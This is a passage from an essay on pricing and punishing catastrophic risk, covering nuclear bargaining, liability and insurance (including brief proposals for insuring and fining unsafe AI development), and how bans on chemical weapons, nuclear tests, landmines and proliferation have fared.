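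Threats can be hard to distinguish from ordinary bargaining. Ginsburg and Shechtman write in *Blackmail* that legal writers have struggled to define blackmail in a way that separates it from lawful threats. Most people accept that a key employee may threaten to resign unless he gets a rise, even when his employer is especially vulnerable, because the employer had no right to his labour. Whether a demand is an offer or a threat depends partly on who was entitled to what, and rivals often dispute those entitlements.

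Coase noticed that the rancher in his example could exploit the farmer. If the farmer expects the rancher to keep three steers, he will pay up to $3 to have only two. If he expects four, he will pay up to $6 to get down to two, so the rancher might enlarge his herd just to raise the price. Coase thought this didn't matter much in the long run, because the herd would still end up the same size.

Among nuclear rivals, the period before an agreement may matter more than the agreement itself. In 1979 NATO announced that it would put new missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate over similar Soviet ones. It began deploying them in November 1983, two months after the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed. A 1987 treaty removed the missiles on both sides, much as Coase would have predicted. But in the intervening years the superpowers had missiles in place that could reach their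 targets within minutes, so a mistake would have been hard to correct.

A purely deterrent threat is less like extortion, because it demands only that the other side not attack. It isn't much like a price either. A shopkeeper gains when a customer pays, so customers never doubt that the shop will accept their money. The victim of an attack gains nothing comparable by retaliating, so the other side can always doubt that it will.

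### Trades that did happen

The best reply to these objections is that nuclear rivals have made bargains anyway. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and surface ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet steps eight days later. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. Russia later sold the United States reactor fuel made from 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads. The sales ran until 2013 and brought Russia about $17 billion.

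Friendlier relations made both of these bargains easier, but more hostile rivals have also reached agreements. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. Each must accept that the listed sites are protected, even if it distrusts the other's intentions and disagrees about Kashmir.

Such deals did require some agreement in advance. Governments had to believe that a signed promise was somewhat binding and that envoys could travel safely. They also had to agree on what to count, and tacit limits need a shared definition too. In the first American-Soviet arms talks, from 1969 to 1972, Soviet negotiators wanted to include American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. The Americans refused, and the two sides reached a limited agreement only by leaving the aircraft out.

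None of this required the two sides to agree that using nuclear weapons was wrong, so the market comparison explains a good deal of arms control. It works best for things that governments can count and exchange in small amounts, such as missiles and tonnes of uranium. It works less well for nuclear use itself. In 1972 Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed that the superpowers renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Nixon and Kissinger objected that this would undermine NATO, which relied on the threat of nuclear use to offset the larger Soviet army. In 1973 the two governments signed a vaguer agreement to consult each other if nuclear war threatened, which left NATO free to use nuclear weapons first.

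## Can a catastrophe be given a price?

Nuclear rivals have traded missiles and uranium, but they have never found a price for nuclear use itself. Krier proposes that AI agents bargain over traffic, noise and pollution, but he says his system also cannot "price the non-negotiable", such as a "recipe for ruin" that would let one person threaten civilisation with an easily made nuclear weapon or pathogen. Someone who plans to release a pathogen isn't looking for a deal. Krier treats stopping such a person as protection from violence, which he considers the state's most important job, and he wants the state to ban such acts outright.

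That answer works inside a country with a capable government, but nuclear-armed states have no authority above them to carry it out. Governments can still forbid catastrophic acts and enforce the ban themselves, or they can return to the idea Krier gave up and try to make the offender pay.

Paying for the risk of a nuclear catastrophe is more plausible than paying for a deliberate attack, which sounds absurd because the attacker would be buying a city's destruction. A government that keeps missiles on high alert doesn't intend a catastrophe, but it makes an accidental one more likely, much as a chemical company does by skimping on valves. Economists have studied for decades how to make companies pay for risks of that kind.

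### Losses that nobody can pay

The usual way to price a harm is liability, under which whoever causes the harm must compensate the victims. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what lawyers call judgment-proof injurers, whose assets are worth less than the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs $100,000 exactly like one that costs $30,000, because he loses everything in both cases.

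Suppose a company worth $10 billion is considering a project with a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss.

True expected cost = 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

Expected cost to the company = 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

The company bears only a thousandth of the expected cost, so it will go ahead for a profit of $1 billion even though the expected harm is $100 billion. It will also take too little care. It wouldn't pay $80 million for a safety measure that halved the risk, because the measure would save it only $50 million, even though it would prevent $50 billion of expected harm.

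Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes injurers pay only if they failed to take proper care. If the courts counted the $80 million measure as proper care, a company would buy it, because doing so would remove all its liability and save it the full $100 million. But the company would pay nothing for the remaining 0.5% risk, which carries an expected harm of $50 billion.

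A leader can be judgment-proof too, because enemies can't take more from him than he has. Suppose a dictator values his own survival at 1,000 units and thinks he has a 90% chance of being killed if he loses a war that is going badly. Certain and fatal retaliation would raise his expected loss by only 100 units, from 900 to 1,000. If he expected to gain more than that from a nuclear strike, even a perfectly credible threat of retaliation wouldn't deter him. Waltz's argument that nuclear war is too destructive to risk assumes a leader who still has a lot to lose.

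### Insurance, near misses and bounties

Shavell's main remedy is to make companies insure themselves against the full harm. A fair premium for the $10 trillion risk would be $100 billion. The requirement is meant to stop a project unless investors expect it to earn more than the premium, since otherwise the company could not afford the insurance.

But insurers can be judgment-proof too. An insurer with $500 billion in assets could lose no more than that, so at a 1% risk it would expect to lose $5 billion and might charge little more. That is 50 times the cost the uninsured company would bear, but still a twentieth of the true cost. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together have less than a tenth of the $10 trillion.

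Insurance can also make people careless. In Shavell's model, fully insured companies take the right amount of care if insurers can observe it and adjust the premium, and no care if insurers can't. An insurer can check that a power company has installed a safety device, but may not notice that it has cut back on staff training. Shavell (2005) adds in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that asset requirements may keep out companies with few assets whose activities would be worthwhile.

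Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce harm despite this problem. Some have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, thinks insurance can help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers, because the market does little to punish companies for those. For advanced AI he proposes a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the few companies it covers. Each member would help pay for the others' disasters, and so would have a reason to monitor the other members.

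Another remedy is to penalise near misses, the smaller AI accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed heavy extra damages for them, because courts can collect the money while the company still exists. A company worth $10 billion cannot pay a $100 billion cost, but to deter it, the expected fine only has to exceed the gain. If the project would earn $1 billion and has a 50% chance of a serious near miss, a fine of just over $2 billion would make it unprofitable.

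The drawback is that companies would hide their near misses. American aviation encourages reporting instead. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and the reports help prevent crashes. Nuclear forces need the same candour. Stanislav Petrov later said his superiors had reprimanded him for failing to fill in his logbook during the false alarm of 1983, and the outside world didn't learn of the incident until the 1990s.

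Bounties could help uncover what companies hide. Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* proposes enormous fines for unsafe AI development, payable to whoever reports it. Insurers would charge more to companies that tried to evade the rules. Someone would still have to collect the fines, and the website suggests a global treaty, a coalition of rich countries or, failing those, the United States acting alone. The last option might work against a foreign laboratory that needs dollars and American customers, but it would do nothing about the American government's own projects.

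An informer also needs protection from the government he informs on. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed Israel's nuclear programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in an Israeli prison.

### Nuclear power as a test

Nuclear power plants are the best real-world test of these remedies, because governments have been pricing their accidents since the 1950s. American companies and their insurers were unwilling to go ahead with reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits their liability. Each plant now buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident at any plant costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion.

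The Fukushima disaster of 2011 has cost about ten times as much. The Japanese government's estimate for compensation, clean-up and dismantling has reached about ¥23 trillion, or roughly $150 billion. Japanese law put no limit on what the plant's owner, TEPCO, had to pay, but TEPCO didn't have the money. The government kept the company solvent and took control of it in 2012. Trout calls the expectation of such a rescue "charity hazard", since it weakens a company's reason to be careful, as a legal cap does.

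The American cap on reactor owners' liability for accidents is a smaller subsidy than it sounds. The world's reactors have had two accidents of the highest severity, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation. If one $150 billion accident happens every 10,000 reactor-years, the expected cost is $15 million per reactor per year, and the cap relieves owners of about $13 million of it. A large reactor sells several hundred million dollars' worth of electricity a year, so paying the full amount would hurt owners but rarely close a plant.

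Sharing the bill also gave the owners a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. But the institute could not close a plant. It criticised the management of Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, for years before the federal regulator shut the plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty.

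So liability and insurance helped, but they worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant. The risk was also unusually easy to price, because thousands of reactor-years give some idea of how often accidents happen, and the worst one so far cost no more than a rich country could pay. Nobody has comparable figures for nuclear war, and no regulator can close a badly run arsenal.

### The people who are not at the table

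Even a perfectly enforced bargain between two nuclear rivals would leave out most of the people a war could kill. The climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that smoke from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could block enough sunlight to cause famines that kill more than 2 billion people, many of them in countries that took no part in the war. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how much smoke would rise and how people would adapt. But if it is even roughly right, the two governments could reach a deal that suits them both while imposing a huge risk on everyone else.

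Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, describe a similar problem with dangerous research, whose risks fall on people outside the market. Some economists would tax or restrict such research, so that researchers take the danger into account without having to bargain with billions of people. Either measure needs a government willing to impose it. The sixteen AI and biotechnology policymakers they interviewed were widely sceptical of existing safeguards, and several thought that governments act only after disasters.

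States have occasionally paid for nuclear harm to foreigners without being forced to. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. A 1972 treaty already made states liable for damage from their satellites. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, a trivial sum for a superpower.

The United States has been less willing to pay for larger harms. Between 1946 and 1958 it tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, and in the 1980s it set up a $150 million compensation fund. A tribunal later awarded the islanders more than $2 billion. Most of that remains unpaid, although the United States could easily afford it, and nobody can force it to pay.

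Krier's coalitions of AI agents might give the citizens of Bangladesh or Kenya a louder voice in other countries' nuclear policies. But their governments already object to those policies and lack the power to make nuclear-armed states listen.

People who haven't been born can't say what they would accept, and they can't receive a payment made today. Economists usually discount future harm, much as players in a repeated game discount later rounds. At 3% a year, a $10 trillion loss 200 years from now counts as about $27 billion today, while at 1% it counts as nearly $1.4 trillion, about fifty times as much. The people most affected by the choice of rate have no say in it. Some places have appointed officials to speak for future generations. The one in Wales, a post filled since 2016, can advise and criticise public bodies but can't overrule them.

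### When a fine becomes a price

Charging for an act may also weaken people's belief that it is wrong. The best-known evidence is Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They dropped it at the start of the seventeenth week.

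| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled, and removing the fine didn't bring it back down. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say their data can't rule out either. One is that parents hadn't known what would happen if they were late too often, and might have feared that the centre would expel their child, until the fine suggested that the worst penalty was 10 shekels. The other is that parents had felt they shouldn't take advantage of a patient teacher, but once there was a charge they thought of the extra time as a service they could buy.

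Fines don't always have this effect. In 2013 the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents who were late to collect their children from its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late collections fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents, justified the fine by the burden on staff, and based the amount on the length of the delay and the parents' income. It could also exclude a child as a last resort. All these differences were present at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. People asked to imagine a fine for lateness also say they would be late less often.

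The findings about parents apply only partly to states. The fine in Haifa was tiny, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough one would have reduced lateness, so their result is no reason to think that the threat of nuclear retaliation encourages nuclear use. Parents may also have come on time out of consideration for a patient teacher, which is not why governments refrain from nuclear use. The explanation based on information applies better to states, because it requires only that people want to know the worst that could happen to them. If sanctions for a small nuclear strike were published, a government would know what penalties to expect.

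The United States seems to have been aware of this problem in September 2022, when Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, publicly warned Russia of "catastrophic consequences" if it used nuclear weapons in Ukraine. He said Washington had given Moscow the details in private. Details make a threat more believable but also reveal its limits. Governments that promised in advance to stop trading with any nuclear attacker could avoid setting such a limit by calling the embargo their minimum response.

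The danger is greatest with small penalties, such as a fixed sanction for making nuclear threats. A government might decide that the threats were worth the money and keep making them with a clearer conscience. The French example suggests that sanctions should grow with the offence and come with a stated reason, so that they remain punishments, in Cooter's sense, rather than fees.

### Trade-offs people refuse to consider

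Some people object to the calculation itself. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as too important to trade off against ordinary goods. It argues that someone who works out what his children are worth in money has already failed as a parent, even if he decides not to sell them.

In one experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy, Johnny, or on equipment and salaries. In some versions he decided quickly, and in others only after long thought. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 1.51 when he quickly chose to save Johnny and 3.43 when he made the same choice slowly. It was highest, at 5.71, when he chose equipment and salaries after long thought. When Robert had to choose between two dying boys, participants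 judged him more kindly if he took his time.

Tetlock and colleagues call a choice between two sacred values a tragic trade-off, and a choice between a sacred value and money a taboo one. The distinction helps explain why so many Americans accepted a nuclear strike in the Iran surveys. The scenario set foreign civilians' lives against American soldiers' lives, so respondents could see it as a tragic choice. They would probably have been much more hostile to a strike that only saved $100 billion. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as tragic or routine. Advocates of precise nuclear weapons do something similar when they talk about the lives these weapons would spare.

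Offering money can also backfire when a government's own weapons programme has become sacred. According to *When Nukes Become Sacred*, researchers asked young, educated Iranians about a deal in which Iran would give up its nuclear programme and the United States would drastically cut military aid to Israel. The roughly 11% who seemed to hold the programme sacred expected the deal to get less support when it also included $40 billion from the European Union. But the sample was small, and governments have often given up weapons programmes in return for economic benefits.

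In March 2026 Polymarket, an online exchange where people bet on events, offered a contract on whether a nuclear weapon would be detonated that year. It withdrew the contract after a backlash, by which time people had traded at least $650,000, according to The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026). The price would have given a rough public estimate of the danger, which is what Hayek valued in prices. But critics also objected that people with secret military information could profit if a bomb went off, and this practical objection doesn't depend on holding a sacred value.

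### The cost of refusing to calculate

Economists reply that societies can't avoid such trade-offs, because money spent on preventing one danger isn't available for another. Many governments make them openly. Dutch law aims to keep each resident's yearly chance of dying in a flood below one in 100,000. The American nuclear regulator has long used a benchmark of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Both countries accept some risk because eliminating it would mean leaving the low-lying parts of the Netherlands or closing every reactor.

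Governments with nuclear weapons also accept some risk of catastrophe, because they think deterrence is worth the chance of an accident. They rarely estimate that chance, which may leave cheap precautions unfunded. Suppose a nuclear war would do $100 trillion of damage, and a better warning system would cut the yearly chance of an accidental one by one in a million. The system would be worth $100 million a year, not counting the lives it might save.

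The one-in-a-million probability in this calculation would have to be a guess. Dutch engineers have centuries of flood records, and reactor designers can test pumps and valves until they fail, but estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war differ by a factor of ten or more. A calculation based on such uncertain estimates can show that a precaution is worth its cost even on cautious assumptions, but it can't show that a risk is small enough to take.

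Governments also have a good reason to keep refusing to calculate whether to use nuclear weapons first. A rival that expects a government to reconsider a first strike in every crisis has to prepare for one, perhaps by putting its own missiles on higher alert. A government that has credibly ruled out a first strike gives its rivals less to fear, and it can still calculate how much to spend on warning systems, hotlines and warhead locks.

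## How have other prohibitions fared with and without central enforcement?

There has been no nuclear attack to punish in 81 years, so the record of non-use provides little evidence about what punishment achieves. Governments have broken other prohibitions on weapons, including some backed by inspectors and formal penalties.

### Chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned chemical and biological weapons in war. It provided no inspectors or penalties, and many governments reserved the right to answer a gas attack in kind, so it was in effect a promise not to use them first. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could reply with gas. Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its camps, but did not use it in battle against Britain or the United States, which held large stocks. In the 1980s Iraq gassed Iranian troops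 and its own Kurdish citizens. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but imposed no penalty on Iraq, which several Council members were supporting.

Fear of retaliation explains most of this pattern, because governments used gas mainly against people who had none. The record of nuclear non-use is better. No government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, even against an enemy that couldn't retaliate in kind.

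The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, banned possession as well as use and set up an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) puts the OPCW's staff at around 500 and its budget at about €70 million a year. The convention's members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, with the United States finishing last, in July 2023. The Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people and no verification system. The Soviet Union joined it in the 1970s and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. But historians know of no large-scale use of germs in war since the Japanese attacks on China, so the lack of inspectors seems to have weakened the ban on possession more than the ban on use.

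Syria was the first serious test of the chemical weapons inspectorate. In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Syria joined the convention within weeks. According to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026), it did so under Russian and American pressure and to avert threatened air strikes. Inspectors then oversaw the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the Security Council promised penalties if Syria broke the deal.

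Syria broke the ban on chemical weapons. According to L'Orient Today, repeated UN and OPCW investigations concluded that government forces had used sarin and chlorine in attacks that killed or injured thousands. Syria and Russia denied this. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions on Syria. That November, Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team that had, weeks earlier, blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

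Individual governments responded to Syria's chemical attacks without Security Council authorisation. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017, and a year later bombed three sites together with Britain and France after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma. The first operation did not stop Syria from using chlorine. The second may have deterred further attacks, but by then Syria had also retaken most of the rebel areas near the capital and had less use for gas. The OPCW has not blamed the government for any attack after Douma, though its investigators are still examining an allegation from May 2019.

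No member of the OPCW has a veto. In 2018 members voted to let the inspectorate name the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Executive Council and hold office, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights monitoring group. Newsday reported that this was the first time they had punished a member in this way. The penalty was minor for Bashar al-Assad's government, which fell in December 2024 to a rebel offensive unrelated to the convention.

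But the suspension did give the next government something to win back. The members restored Syria's vote in July 2026, and a month later inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The work is slow, and by March only 7 of 26 known problems with Syria's declarations had been resolved, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Investigators did not publish their findings on an October 2016 helicopter attack until January, and inspectors who went to a base to see 75 gas cylinders learned that the cylinders had reportedly been sent to a scrapyard. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reports that the United States has since stopped funding the search for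 chemical weapons and their destruction.

In Ukraine, OPCW inspectors can confirm a breach but can't say who committed it. They have repeatedly found CS, a tear gas, in samples from the battlefield. The convention lets police use CS but forbids armies to use it as a weapon. The Moscow Times (2025) notes that the OPCW blamed neither side, and that each accuses the other. Ukraine says its forces don't use CS grenades, and told the OPCW that more than 2,862 of its servicemen had sought treatment for symptoms of chemical exposure. The UK government cites over 10,000 breaches reported by Ukraine and a finding by Dutch and German intelligence that Russia is escalating its use of chemical weapons. Britain wants the OPCW to name the perpetrators under its existing powers. The director-general replied that he has the power to do so only for Syria, and that members would have to decide separately on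 any other country. He also said he could not investigate allegations from Sudan on his own initiative.

The OPCW is only partly the kind of institution that Hadfield and Weingast describe, which declares who has done wrong and leaves the punishment to others. Its members have still shown disapproval through elections. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time running to win a seat on the Executive Council. It got 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, according to a report in Ukrainian, УНН's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026).

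Negotiators banned even tear gas in battle, for much the same reason that Schelling wanted no exception for small nuclear weapons. Soldiers who see a cloud of gas can't tell at once what it is and may reply with something worse. The United States used thousands of tonnes of CS, a tear gas, in Vietnam and argued that the 1925 Geneva Protocol didn't cover it. The 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention closed that loophole. If armies now get used to tear gas again, the ban will have weakened in practice without any government arguing for the change.

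### Nuclear tests

The ban on nuclear tests has held fairly well without ever taking legal effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, but it enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. Eight have not: the United States, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran. A ninth, Russia, withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and since then only North Korea has openly tested, between 2006 and 2017 (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*).

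Punishment doesn't explain the restraint on nuclear testing very well. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in 1998 and had lifted most of them by the end of 2001. In 2008 it persuaded the countries that export nuclear technology to exempt India from their rules. Neither India nor Pakistan has tested again, even though the penalties turned out to be light. North Korea has tested six times despite far heavier penalties.

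Self-interest explains more of the halt in nuclear testing. *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, notes that the United States conducted more than half of the world's 2,000-odd nuclear explosions. China conducted 45. The halt therefore preserves an American lead in knowledge, while other nuclear-armed states avoid the expense and protest that tests would bring. In Losey's *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (2025), the experts interviewed expected that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. That makes the halt nearly self-enforcing for the United States, as long as it believes its rivals are complying.

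In autumn 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, so it was unclear whether he meant explosions or missile launches. Russia also threatened to resume testing. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that Trump accused Russia and China of conducting secret tests, which both deny.

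In February 2026 American officials gave details, alleging that China had set off a small nuclear explosion near its old test site at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. According to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, the Americans claimed that China had muffled the explosion by "de-coupling", which means setting it off inside a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the rock. CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs the treaty's sensors, confirmed that it had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. But its network can identify nuclear explosions only above about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. These events were far smaller, and it could not determine their cause. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) cited the organisation's statement when it rejected the charge.

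Once in force, the test-ban treaty would let inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice, which might settle the matter. But the accuser and the accused are both among the nine states keeping it from taking effect, and they have been looking for substitutes. In autumn 2026 the United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn what a muffled nuclear test looks like on its sensors (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). It is also pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). As of October, no state was openly violating the ban, according to the Arms Control Association. The halt in testing has survived a year of threats, but if it fails, unverifiable suspicions of cheating will be a likely cause.

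### Landmines

The treaty banning anti-personnel mines, signed in Ottawa in 1997, has no inspectorate and no penalties. It worked well for two decades. More than 160 states joined, and members destroyed over 50 million mines, but Russia, China, India and the United States stayed out.

Five countries near Russia have left the Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew in 2025 and Finland in early 2026, according to Ouvry, a maker of protective equipment. Lithuania also became the first country to quit the treaty against cluster munitions. Ukraine, which is fighting on some of the most heavily mined land in the world, announced that it was suspending its obligations under the Ottawa treaty. That treaty doesn't provide for suspension, and a member that gives notice of withdrawal during a war remains bound until the war ends.

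These governments withdrew without breaking the treaty, so there was no violation to punish. They decided that mines would help stop a Russian invasion and that it made no sense to go without them when Russia used them freely. The Ottawa treaty bans members from using mines even against an enemy that uses them. The norm against nuclear use is easier to keep in this respect, because most people who hold it allow retaliation. But the withdrawals are discouraging for the ban treaty on nuclear weapons, which is just as strict and has the same kind of members. When the most dangerous states refuse to join a treaty, it is least attractive to their neighbours.

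### North Korea and Iran

Of nuclear prohibitions, the one against the spread of weapons comes closest to having central enforcement. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count nuclear material in states that have promised not to make bombs. If a state hides something, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, which can order sanctions. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The system deserves some of the credit, as do American alliances, because the United States protected South Korea and Taiwan while pressing them to abandon their weapons programmes.

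A state that is willing to endure the penalties can still build nuclear weapons, as North Korea did. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing its main reactor site, but feared a war that would devastate Seoul, which lies within range of North Korean artillery. It instead made a deal, which collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council eventually banned most of its exports and capped its oil imports. But enforcement depended on China and Russia, and in 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. Nobody has attacked North Korea, and it now has dozens of warheads.

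Iran stayed in the treaty. After its secret enrichment plant was exposed in 2002, it faced years of sanctions, and in 2015 it agreed to strict limits and intrusive inspections in return for relief. If a party to the agreement complained that Iran was cheating, the old sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so none could use its veto to protect Iran, and the Council has never had a penalty that was harder to block.

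The United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Iran then exceeded the deal's limits, and by mid-2025 it held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later, without Security Council authority. In September Britain, France and Germany used a mechanism in the deal to restore UN sanctions. The sanctions were legally binding but badly enforced, because Russia and China refused to recognise them.

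The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026, also without the Council's authority. Both governments say they were removing a nuclear threat. Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute notes in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* that UN human rights experts condemned the 2025 American attack as a violation of international law. The bombing damaged buildings that inspectors already knew about and caused the inspectors to lose access, so outsiders now know less about where the uranium is. In late March Iran threatened to leave the treaty.

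Iran let inspectors in and was bombed, while North Korea threw them out and wasn't. A government comparing the two might conclude that it should finish a bomb before anyone can attack, but that would be too simple, since artillery and China protected North Korea long before it had a warhead. Wan reports that some states are reconsidering whether to get their own nuclear weapons, though he attributes this to the war in Ukraine.

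| Prohibition | Who could enforce it | What breaches led to | The norm in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using chemical weapons | Inspectors who report; the Security Council, subject to veto; single states | Syria: air strikes and a suspended vote. Ukraine: no official finding of who was responsible | Damaged, though no government defends using gas |
| Using biological weapons | Almost nobody | No known large-scale use since 1945 | Strong |
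| Testing nuclear weapons | Sensors, but no site inspections; single states | Brief sanctions on India and Pakistan, heavy ones on North Korea | Holding, under suspicion |
| Using landmines | Nobody | Members left lawfully | Collapsing near Russia |
| Acquiring nuclear weapons | Inspectors; the Security Council, subject to veto; single states | Sanctions on North Korea; sanctions and war for Iran | Mostly holding |

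Across these five cases, stronger enforcement has not gone with stronger norms. The norms against biological weapons and nuclear tests have held up well with little enforcement, while the chemical weapons ban has its own inspectorate and has suffered the most open breaches. How much armies want a weapon seems to matter more. Germs are hard to aim and may infect the attacker's own troops, whereas mines are effective. Five cases can't prove this, and enforcers may have put the most effort into the bans that were hardest to keep. But if military demand does matter more, nuclear non-use is safest while generals see little use for the weapons. Precise low-yield weapons are therefore a worry, because generals may find them more useful.

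### The case for a true centre

In every case above, a strong state could protect itself or its friend. In 1946 the United States proposed a system meant to prevent that. The proposal drew on the work of a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The committee reasoned that if governments ran their own nuclear plants, inspectors would have to prove that a legal plant had an illegal purpose. It therefore recommended that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever their intentions.

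Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch added penalties for violations. He said "there must be no veto" protecting those who broke their promises. The United States would destroy its bombs only in the final stage, once the controls were working.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order of Baruch's plan. He proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy all existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed with no means of checking whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Neither government could trust the other to keep its side of the exchange, and no authority yet existed that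 could have guaranteed it.

In late December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then failed in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Stalin already had a bomb project under way and probably wouldn't have accepted any version. The United States did little to persuade him, and began testing bombs at Bikini Atoll two weeks after Baruch presented the plan. The plan's lack of a veto would also have looked worse to Moscow, because most of the commission's members were American allies.

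Others thought controlling the bomb alone was not enough. Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born publisher, argued in his bestseller *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945) that wars happen between groups that have no common ruler, and stop when one law covers both. In his account, cities fought each other until kingdoms absorbed them, and nations would keep fighting until a world government absorbed them too. Albert Einstein proposed giving such a government the secret of the bomb and a monopoly of military power. He said he feared its tyranny, but feared another war more.

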